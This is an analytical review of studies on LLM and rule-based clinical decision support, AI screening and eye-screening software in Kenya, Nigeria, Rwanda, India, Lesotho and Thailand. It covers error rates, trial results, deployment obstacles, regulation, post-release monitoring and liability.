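An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Penda's own quality team checked 99 of its responses and found none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which a panel of trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The research team also included Penda staff. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), 37 of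 which raised major concerns.

Most of the harmful responses involved an unsuitable medicine or left out an important possible diagnosis. The panel also found invented or inaccurate content in 50 responses. In one case, the model read "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

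Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared fully or partly in the officer's final notes. The panel also found safety concerns in the officers' own first notes in 547 records. Officers removed or reduced a risk in the final notes of 118 of these records, about a fifth, even though the model had addressed nearly all of the problems. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers took up harmful advice more readily than helpful advice.

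The comparison is less clear than these percentages suggest. Thirty-seven of the responses were harmful because the model left out an important diagnosis. If the officer had also left it out, the final notes would contain the same omission even though the officer hadn't followed any advice. This could easily have happened, since officers made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all records. Helpful advice, by contrast, counts only if the officer changes something.

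The tool reduced a risk in 118 records and gave harmful advice in 67. This balance favours the tool only if the risks in the two sets of records are equally serious. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice had led to a bad outcome for the patient.

Harmful advice reached the final notes most often among patients aged 40 to 59, the oldest group with more than a few records. The notes included 13 of the 15 harmful recommendations for this group, compared with 25 of 56 for patients aged 18 to 39. The numbers are small, but chronic disease is more common at this age, and many patients already take medicines that a new prescription could affect.

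### Checking plans against the patient

The Kenyan ratings of notes are all limited by the fact that the judges did not meet the patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The study, funded by the Gates Foundation and the World Bank, involved 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the main providers in rural public clinics.

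Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, received comments on it from an LLM and then wrote a revised plan. An on-site physician then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so neither of the health worker's plans affected care. The physician later compared the two plans without being told which the health worker had written with the LLM's help. Patients with relevant symptoms also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had planned to order them.

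After receiving the LLM's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and test orders for 33%. They reported that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Judgements of the plans depended on who assessed them.

| Judges | Patients | First plans with an error | Change after LLM advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64% | −0.9 percentage points (not significant) |
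| On-site physicians | 59 selected for a second review | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Academic physicians who read the notes | The same 59 | 63% | −15.8 points |

The researchers chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had found the first plan harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans, so these patients do not represent the rest. Still, both sets of judges assessed the same plans for these patients, and only the judges who relied on notes saw a clear improvement. For the larger group, the margin of error runs from 4 points fewer errors to about 2 points more, which rules out an improvement as large as the one the academic physicians saw.

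For the first 169 patients, the on-site physicians mistakenly always saw the initial plan before the revised one, and they tended to judge whichever plan came first more harshly. Abaluck and colleagues corrected the error and compared the physicians' ratings only for later patients.

High blood pressure seems to explain much of the disagreement between the academic and on-site physicians. The LLM led health workers to change their plans for patients with uncontrolled hypertension, and the academics expected larger health gains from these changes than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better, but the on-site physicians had spoken to the patients and may have known that someone who came with a fever was unlikely to begin lifelong treatment. Who was right is the most important open question for chronic disease in the Nigerian results,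 and only a study that followed these patients could answer it.

The results for laboratory tests were clearer. After receiving the LLM's advice, health workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but also dropped one that would have been positive. They added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and each set of added tests found only one case. About 11% of the adults eligible for the anaemia comparison had abnormal results, so 27 tests chosen at random would have found about three cases. The LLM increased testing without directing it to the right people. Health workers and physicians both missed most cases of anaemia.

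Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the LLM's recommendations by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plans closer together and 35% would have moved them further apart. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plans closer, barely more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. The main safeguard in all of these tools is that a human makes the final decision, but here the health workers filtered out little of the unhelpful advice.

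One possible reason is that the health workers' notes lacked the detail the LLM needed to give good advice. To test this, the researchers gave the LLM the physician's record of the patient's symptoms and examination together with the health worker's plan. Its recommendations on tests improved, but it still made an average of more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan further from the physician's. Better notes would therefore solve only part of the problem. The physician's plan is not always correct, so some of these recommendations may have been good.

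The health workers also knew that the physician would treat the patient, and the researchers had told them not to discuss a diagnosis. They might have been more careful about following the advice if the patient's treatment had depended on it.

### Questions from community health workers

Community health workers have less training than clinical officers and could gain more from advice, but the published results come from written questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda. Software turned the recordings into text, and nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions as incomplete or hard to hear.

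Rwandan general practitioners and nurses answered the remaining questions, as did five LLMs. Expert reviewers then scored the answers to 506 of these questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. All five LLMs scored higher than the local clinicians on every criterion. The best, Gemini-2, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. Four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda, and the fifth, Meditron, gave unusable answers in that language.

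Much of the LLMs' advantage may come from the length of their answers. The clinicians wrote briefly, so they did well on leaving out irrelevant material but poorly on including everything important. The reviewers seemed to prefer the LLMs' longer, more structured answers. A community health worker in a patient's home might prefer a short answer. The study did not test whether the workers would understand or follow either kind.

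The nurses also made the task easier than real use by removing about a fifth of the questions. A worker who sends an incomplete question to a phone app would still get an answer, and the Nigerian study suggests that an LLM gives worse advice on tests when the notes contain less information about the patient.

An answer cost less than half a US cent from an LLM, US$3.80 from a nurse and US$5.43 from a general practitioner, though Rutunda and colleagues think they paid the clinicians more than such a service normally would. Checking the LLM's answers would cost far more than producing them. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and if each asked one question per working day, having experts review every answer would cost more than US$13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its reviewers. A national programme could therefore check only a sample.

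*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that LLMs also did well against local clinicians on written cases in Kenya. Studies from two countries now support the claim that LLMs can answer local medical questions well. Neither study involved patients, and Penda's trial shows that good advice does not always lead to a measurable benefit.

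*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) reports that by October 2025, researchers in the region were launching studies with community health workers, including some in which the workers could speak to an LLM in a local language. Rutunda and colleagues also report that field studies and evaluations of patients' outcomes have begun.

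## What limits deployment outside the model

A correct flag helps a patient only if a confirmatory test and treatment follow, and officers at Penda's Kenyan clinics rarely tested the people they had classed as at risk of diabetes. The best evidence on improving this follow-up comes from trials of an older kind of software without a trained model.

### Trials of rule-based decision support

Rule-based decision support turns a written treatment guideline into fixed instructions. For example, if a patient on a low dose still has a blood pressure above 140/90 mmHg, the software advises a higher dose. The rules are not learned from data, so overfitting and data leakage cannot explain a disappointing trial. The researchers randomly assigned whole villages or health centres, because staff who used the software for some patients would probably treat their other patients differently too.

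*SMARThealth India* (Peiris, Praveen and colleagues, 2019) tested a tablet app in 54 villages around 18 health centres in rural Andhra Pradesh. Community health workers visited adults aged 40 or over, measured their blood pressure and glucose, and asked about smoking and past illness. The app estimated cardiovascular risk with a WHO chart that does not need a cholesterol test, then sent the records of high-risk people to the health centre's doctor with advice on medicines. All the centres started without the app, and every six months another six centres, chosen at random, began using it. A separate survey team measured the results without knowing which villages had the app.

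Uptake was high. The workers screened 86% of the adults on the survey team's list, and doctors saw 70% of the people the workers flagged. But the share of high-risk people with a systolic pressure (the upper reading) below 140 mmHg was 41.2% with the app and 39.2% without it (adjusted odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.35).

One reason is that the workers and the survey team flagged different people. The survey team classed 11,484 people as high risk. The workers used the same protocol and type of blood-pressure monitor 6 to 18 months later, but flagged only 4,280 of them, along with 4,139 people the survey team had classed as lower risk. As a result, only 37% of the trial's evaluation group received the full programme. Peiris and colleagues had designed the trial to detect an improvement of 6 percentage points across the group, which would have required an improvement of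 about 16 points among those who received the programme.

Most of the disagreement came from blood pressure, which varies from day to day. More than half of the survey team's high-risk group qualified on blood pressure alone, mostly because of a systolic reading above 160 or a diastolic reading above 100. Suppose a woman's systolic pressure averages 155, with a standard deviation of 10 between visits. She has a 31% chance of exceeding 160 on any one visit, so two visits will put her on different sides of that threshold 43% of the time. A trained model that uses a single blood-pressure reading would be just as unstable near its threshold.

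A heatwave may also have hidden some of the benefit, because heat lowers blood pressure. Temperatures in the state reached 48°C while two-thirds of the centres were still waiting for the app. Systolic pressure during the heatwave was 14.6 mmHg below its starting level, compared with 5.4 mmHg below in the first six months. The analysis adjusted for the time period, which should have removed much of this effect.

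Exposure was only part of the problem. Among the people both teams flagged, 54% took blood-pressure medicine with the app and 48% without it, but blood pressure was not clearly better controlled with the app. At the workers' first follow-up visit, a quarter of patients said they were taking none of the recommended medicines.

Prabhakaran, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of an mHealth-Based Electronic Decision Support System for Integrated Management*, followed 3,698 patients with high blood pressure or diabetes at 40 health centres in Haryana and Karnataka for a year. At half the centres, a nurse entered each patient's results into a system called mWellcare and printed a treatment recommendation for the doctor. Systolic pressure fell by 13.7 mmHg with the system and 12.7 mmHg without it. HbA1c fell by 0.48 percentage points with the system and 0.58 without it. Both differences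 between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The comparison centres received almost the same support as the other centres, except for the software. The researchers trained their doctors and nurses, put up treatment charts, and paid for a chronic disease nurse at the 30 centres across both groups that had none. They also pressed every centre to keep medicines in stock. Prabhakaran and colleagues think these measures produced the large improvements in both groups, which is plausible, but the trial had no group without the measures for comparison. Patients also joined when their readings were high, and unusually high readings tend to fall by the next measurement even without treatment.

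Doctors accepted 68% of the system's recommendations for high blood pressure and 69% of those for diabetes. The most common reason for refusing was that the centre did not have the drug, a problem that a more accurate model would not have solved. Metformin, the usual first medicine for diabetes, was in stock about 80% of the time, but sulfonylureas, a common second choice, were in stock less than half the time.

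*A Cluster-Randomized, Controlled Trial of a Simplified Multifaceted Management Program* (Tian, Ajay and colleagues, 2015) reports more success with a simpler programme, SimCard. The trial covered 2,086 people at high cardiovascular risk in 27 villages in Tibet and 20 in Haryana. In the villages assigned to the programme, health workers with a smartphone app saw patients every month to encourage them to take two medicines and change two habits. The share of people who reported taking blood-pressure medicine rose by 25.5 percentage points more than in the comparison villages, and systolic pressure fell by 2.7 mmHg more. Habits did not change significantly. According to *A qualitative evaluation of a simplified cardiovascular management program in Tibet, China*, the workers in Tibet were village doctors with basic medical training who could prescribe. In Andhra Pradesh, the community health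 workers could only refer patients to a doctor.

### Treatment at home in Lesotho

Two trials published in 2026 tested letting lay workers also start treatment. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in 103 remote villages in Lesotho, each with an elected community health worker who had no formal medical education. After a week of training, the workers screened 6,641 adults at home and enrolled 547 with a blood pressure of 140/90 or more.

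In the comparison villages, the worker gave advice and referred people to the nearest health facility. In the other villages, the worker had two more days of training and prescribed a single pill that combines two blood-pressure medicines. A tablet app guided the worker on which of the pill's two strengths to prescribe and when to refer a patient.

Both groups had the same screening, so the trial measures the effect of what happens after a positive result. Among people not yet on treatment, 86% in the home-treatment villages had started it within six months, compared with 29% of those the workers referred. After a year, the figures were 88% and 37%, so nearly two-thirds of the referred people had still not started treatment despite a correct diagnosis.

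The difference in blood pressure was smaller. After a year, 58% of people in the home-treatment villages had a reading below 140/90, compared with 48% in the others (adjusted odds ratio 1.52, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.29). Almost half of the participants were already taking medicine at the start, which left less room for the programme to help. Blood pressure also fell considerably in the referral group. Gerber and colleagues counted people without a final reading as uncontrolled. Among those with a reading, 69% in the home-treatment villages and 55% in the others were below 140/90.

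The lower end of the confidence interval is very close to 1, and the workers who gave the treatment also measured its result. They used automatic monitors, and the app averaged the last two of three readings, which reduces the risk of bias. Nine people in the home-treatment group had to change medicine because of swollen ankles. Three people died in that group and six in the other, too few to compare.

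| Trial | Who led the care | Comparison | Difference in systolic pressure, mmHg (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peiris and colleagues, India | Community health workers and health centre doctors | Periods without the app | +0.3 (−3.6 to 4.1) |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, India | Nurses and doctors at health centres | Nurses, training and charts, but no software | −1.0 (−4.6 to 2.7) |
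| Tian and colleagues, China and India | Health workers, including village doctors | Villages without the programme | −2.7 |
| Gerber and colleagues, Lesotho | Lay workers who could prescribe | Home screening and referral | −4.2 (−7.6 to −0.8) |

The pattern suggests that prescribing close to home matters more than the software, but the trials also differ in patients, medicines and comparison groups. Programmes that made more changes had larger effects. Gerber and colleagues describe a project in rural China with 33,995 participants, where village doctors prescribed discounted or free medicines and patients measured their own blood pressure. Systolic pressure fell by 14.5 mmHg, and deaths also fell.

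The diabetes trial in the same villages was inconclusive. Gerber, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, let community health workers start patients on metformin and increase the dose. After a year, average HbA1c was 6.5% with home treatment and 7.1% with referral. The adjusted difference was 0.46 points, with a confidence interval from a 1.14-point reduction to a 0.22-point increase. The researchers had planned for 240 people in the main analysis but found only 103 who were eligible.

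That shortage also limits the value of a screening model. The workers gave a finger-prick test to 5,785 adults who were at least 40 or overweight, and 252 of them had diabetes, including people who already knew it. That is about 56 tests and two or three patients per village. A questionnaire that halved the testing would save each worker about 28 finger-pricks, but most of the work is caring for those few patients for years.

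There is little evidence on deaths and complications. *Effect of a community-based intervention for cardiovascular risk factor control* (2026) reports that home visits by community health workers in Gadchiroli, India, improved blood pressure control in people aged 50 or over. Stroke deaths also fell in the last two and a half years of the programme, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

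### The scale and reach of India's screening programme

India has built the largest screening programme of this kind. A community health worker visits everyone aged 30 or over at home and fills in the CBAC questionnaire. A nurse-midwife then measures blood pressure and glucose at a weekly clinic and refers people with high results to a medical officer. The government's press office, PIB, reported that the programme had screened 415 million people for high blood pressure and 413 million for diabetes by August 2026. If the figures count each person once, this would be more than half of India's roughly 700 million people aged 30 or over.

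The published results look very good. In a reply to parliament in 2025, reported by Lokmat Times, a minister gave the following totals.

| | High blood pressure | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 389 million | 387 million |
| Diagnosed | 51.3 million (13% of those screened) | 34.5 million (9%) |
| Under treatment | 47.4 million (92% of those diagnosed) | 28.3 million (82%) |

These treatment rates probably leave out people who never go to the health centre after a referral, because the rates cover only people with a recorded diagnosis. In the Rajasthan pilot, about a third of those referred for high blood pressure never went. The figures also do not show whether a patient counts as "under treatment" after one prescription or only after months of taking the medicine.

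The screening totals are uncertain. PIB's *Update on Ayushman Arogya Mandir (AAMs)* (2025) gave 360.5 million diabetes screenings by October 2025, about 26 million fewer than the minister had reported a few months earlier. A running total cannot fall, so either the two figures come from different counts or someone corrected the records.

*Coverage of a Population-Based Non-Communicable Disease Screening Program* (Lognathan, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found almost no screening in a household survey of 600 randomly chosen adults in Nuh, a poor, mostly rural district of Haryana, in December 2019 and January 2020. The screening programme had started there in 2018, with a target of screening 50% of adults in the first year and 65% in the second.

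| What people in Nuh reported | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| They knew their community health worker | 89.2% |
| The worker had listed their household | 66.5% |
| The worker had asked the CBAC questions | 2.5% |
| The worker had measured their waist | 0.9% |
| Someone had screened them for diabetes or high blood pressure | 2.1% |

The workers had reached most homes, so distance does not explain the low figures. In interviews, staff and officials said that chronic disease was a low priority, equipment was missing and incentives went unpaid. Lognathan and colleagues relied on people's memories, and social unrest in the district may have affected the answers. Nuh may also be an extreme case. Their paper cites a similar survey in which blood-pressure screening coverage was about 60% in two districts of Delhi and just over 30% in two districts of Uttar Pradesh.

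National totals have grown greatly since then, so the survey does not measure current coverage. The programme is still expanding. In September 2026, the state of Bihar started a door-to-door campaign to screen about 60 million people (Ramashankar, 2026, *Bihar launches statewide health drive to screen six crore people*). Community health workers will again fill in the CBAC forms, and the campaign also covers three cancers, heart disease, fatty liver disease and chronic lung disease (IANS, 2026, *Bihar CM launches campaign for early detection, treatment of non-communicable diseases*).

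### What a hurried interview does to the answers

An earlier study in Bihar suggests how those forms will be filled in. *Capacity building among frontline health workers (FHWs) in screening for cardiovascular diseases* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-day training for 61 community health workers and 14 nurse-midwives. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 12.9 to 22.1 out of 29. The researchers then observed the workers at their health facilities, typically more than a year later.

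Half of the community health workers measured waists poorly, and 72% could not correctly calculate a score on the Community Based Assessment Checklist (CBAC). About half had no CBAC forms, and 28% had no suitable measuring tape. Only one facility in five had everything it needed for the weekly clinic. Two-thirds of facilities had no internet connection to send data, a third had no working tablet with the programme's software, and a quarter had no glucose strips.

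Eleven workers said the form's length irritated families, and five said people were too busy to answer so many questions. Several were uncomfortable measuring men's waists, and one was afraid a man might harm her. Fifteen complained that they received one form and had to pay for photocopies themselves, so they sometimes recorded two people on the same form. The programme had promised ten rupees per form, but eleven workers had not been paid.

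Each of these problems changes a model's inputs. The 52-year-old shopkeeper with a waist of 84 cm scores 4 on CBAC, including one point for her waist. If a worker without a tape guesses that her waist is below 80 cm, she scores 3 and loses her priority for the clinic under either official threshold. Workers who avoid measuring men would make such errors more often for men, and a model that treats a blank as zero would underestimate men's risk in particular.

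People may misreport their habits. A woman may deny using tobacco if her mother-in-law is listening, and a man who wants the interview to end may agree that he exercises. Suppose that 60% of people with diabetes and 30% of people without it are inactive. If a random quarter of the answers in each group are wrong, the reported shares become 55% and 40%, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15.

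In the accurate data from careful research interviews, inactivity multiplies the odds of diabetes by 3.5, but in the hurried interviews it multiplies them by only 1.8. A model trained on the accurate data would therefore give too much weight to each answer from a hurried interview, even if the two groups of patients were identical. This is dataset shift caused by how people collect the data, and a validation study with well-paid research staff cannot detect it.

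Long questionnaires make data collection less reliable. A model that gains a little accuracy from 20 more questions in a research dataset may lose it in deployment if families stop cooperating halfway through. Paying workers per form also rewards them for finishing, whether or not the answers are right.

If two people share a form, nobody can reliably link the answers to either person's blood test, and a model trained on the records would learn from data that mixes up patients. India is trying to connect screening results to a national health ID. IANS's *Over 153 crore cancer screenings done so far under national programmes* (2026) reports about 990 million IDs and about 1 billion linked records. This averages about one record per ID, but managing a chronic disease takes a series of readings over many years.

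### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is the best-documented case of a strong model in a difficult setting. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and used to send the images to eye specialists, whose answers could take weeks. The software returned a result within minutes and had matched specialists in laboratory tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google, examines its use in 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019.

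Some clinics had no room that staff could darken. Pupils shrink in bright light, which makes the photographs dim or blurred, and the software rejected images it could not grade reliably. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. The study's rules then required the nurse to refer the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse could see the eye was healthy. As a result, some patients faced a long journey and a day without pay, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part.

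A model's published specificity is misleading if clinics also refer patients whose images the software rejects. If the software wrongly flags 5% of healthy people with usable images, and the clinic also refers the 21% whose images are unusable, then 25% of healthy people are referred (21% plus 5% of the other 79%). Specificity falls from 95% in the laboratory to 75% in the clinic.

Slow and unreliable internet was the other obstacle. At some clinics, each image took a minute or more to upload while patients waited in line. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 people instead of the usual 200. The Lesotho app avoided this problem because its rules ran on the tablet and it sent the data whenever it found a connection. A small risk model can also run on the tablet, but a large language model on a company's servers needs a connection each time it is used.

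Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, where retina specialists checked the software's readings. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. The specialists had a sensitivity of 85% and a similar specificity. Brant and colleagues reported in 2025 that the software had screened more than 600,000 people in southern India. In a sample of 4,537 patients, it had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% for the most severe disease.

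Faster results can also lead more patients to follow up on a referral, but many still do not. In a randomized trial in Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) gave some patients an immediate result from eye-screening software and others a result from a human reader a few days later. Among those referred, 52% of the first group and 40% of the second went to the eye clinic.

### Rules for diagnostic software

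Most international advice on these tools comes from WHO. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out principles such as protecting patients' control over decisions, making systems transparent and holding identifiable people accountable. *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) advises regulators to ask for documentation of a model from the choice of training data to its performance after release, and for validation on data independent of the training set. WHO cannot enforce any of this, so patients' protection depends on national law.

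India has regulated software intended for diagnosis as a medical device since 2020. Manufacturers classify devices into four risk classes, from A (low) to D (high), and the government phased in licences for them by October 2023. In October 2025, the national regulator published draft guidance on medical software that addresses AI more directly. Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, has had specific rules for medical software since 2022. A company applying to sell an AI product there must describe the datasets it used for training and validation and justify its choice of technique.

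Both systems depend on what the manufacturer says the product is for. A company that sells an app for detecting kidney disease is clearly selling a medical device. The seller of a general-purpose language model usually makes no such claim, and the model becomes a diagnostic tool only when a clinic or researcher prompts it for a diagnosis. The organisation that writes the prompt would then probably count as the manufacturer, but a district health office or small charity may not know this or have the staff to prepare an application. Paper scores such as the Indian Diabetes Risk Score need no licence, but an app that does the same addition may need one.

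A regulator approves a particular version of a language model, but the company can replace the model on its servers at any time. In the Mirzapur results, changing the layout of the prompt took two models from useful to no better than guessing, which suggests that every new version needs testing on local patients. Programmes can reduce the risk by contracting for a fixed version or running an open model themselves.

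### Who monitors a model after release

Manufacturers have the main legal duty to watch for problems, and in India health workers can also report harm to a national monitoring programme for medical devices. Such systems work for a device that breaks or injures someone, but they work badly for a screening tool, because a person wrongly classed as healthy goes home and nobody knows about the error.

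A programme therefore has to test some of the people the tool did not flag to find missed cases. In the earlier screening example, the tool left 675 of 1,000 adults unflagged, 10 of whom had diabetes. If the programme tested a random 500 unflagged people each month, it would expect to find about 7 cases. Finding 15 would suggest that the share of missed cases had doubled, but a smaller increase could go unnoticed for months. At the Indian price of 29 rupees for an additional finger-prick, this check would cost about 14,500 rupees a month, plus the confirmatory tests.

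Checking a model's diagnoses of chronic kidney disease requires laboratory tests. A programme could send a small random set of samples to a hospital, but if it cannot afford this, it cannot know whether its model works.

The cost of monitoring is often easy to miss in trials. In Lesotho, supervisors checked the workers' records, a data team at a Swiss hospital checked them again, and a study physician reviewed every reported side effect. A health ministry that adopts the app would have to pay for these people. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, WHO recommends that governments require independent audits after release for models used on a large scale, and that the auditors publish results broken down by characteristics such as age and disability. Few countries have auditors who could do this today.

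Monitoring also needs someone with the authority to act on the results. If missed cases double, a district officer has to be able to lower the threshold or stop using the tool. The contract should name that person. It should also give the programme access to its own predictions and outcomes, because a vendor that holds all the data can delay such a decision indefinitely.

### Who answers for a wrong result

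Suppose a man with diabetes scores just below a tool's threshold. The community health worker follows her training and does not refer him, and two years later he loses his sight. The developer can reply that the tool achieved its stated sensitivity of 80%. The ministry chose the threshold, but it had only enough test strips for people who scored above it.

Ordinary legal categories fit this case poorly. A product is usually defective if it falls short of what its maker promised, but this one performed as promised. A health worker is negligent if she does less than a competent colleague would, but a competent colleague would have relied on the same score. A clinical officer who accepts a language model's bad advice is in a weaker position, because the officer has the training to reject it and makes the final decision. But it would be unfair to blame only the officer if the software gave no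 way to recognise the error.

WHO warned in its 2021 guidance that responsibility can become so widely shared that nobody accepts it, and discussed holding everyone who develops or deploys an AI system jointly responsible. In its 2024 guidance, it also raised the possibility of funds that compensate injured patients without proof of fault. Such funds would suit screening, where some missed cases are a predictable result of the chosen threshold, but a poor country would have to find the money.

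Patients in free public programmes may have the fewest legal options. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that medical services provided free to everyone fall outside consumer protection law, so a person harmed by the national screening programme would probably have to sue for negligence in the ordinary civil courts. That requires medical records, which in Bihar might be only half of a photocopied form, as well as time and money.
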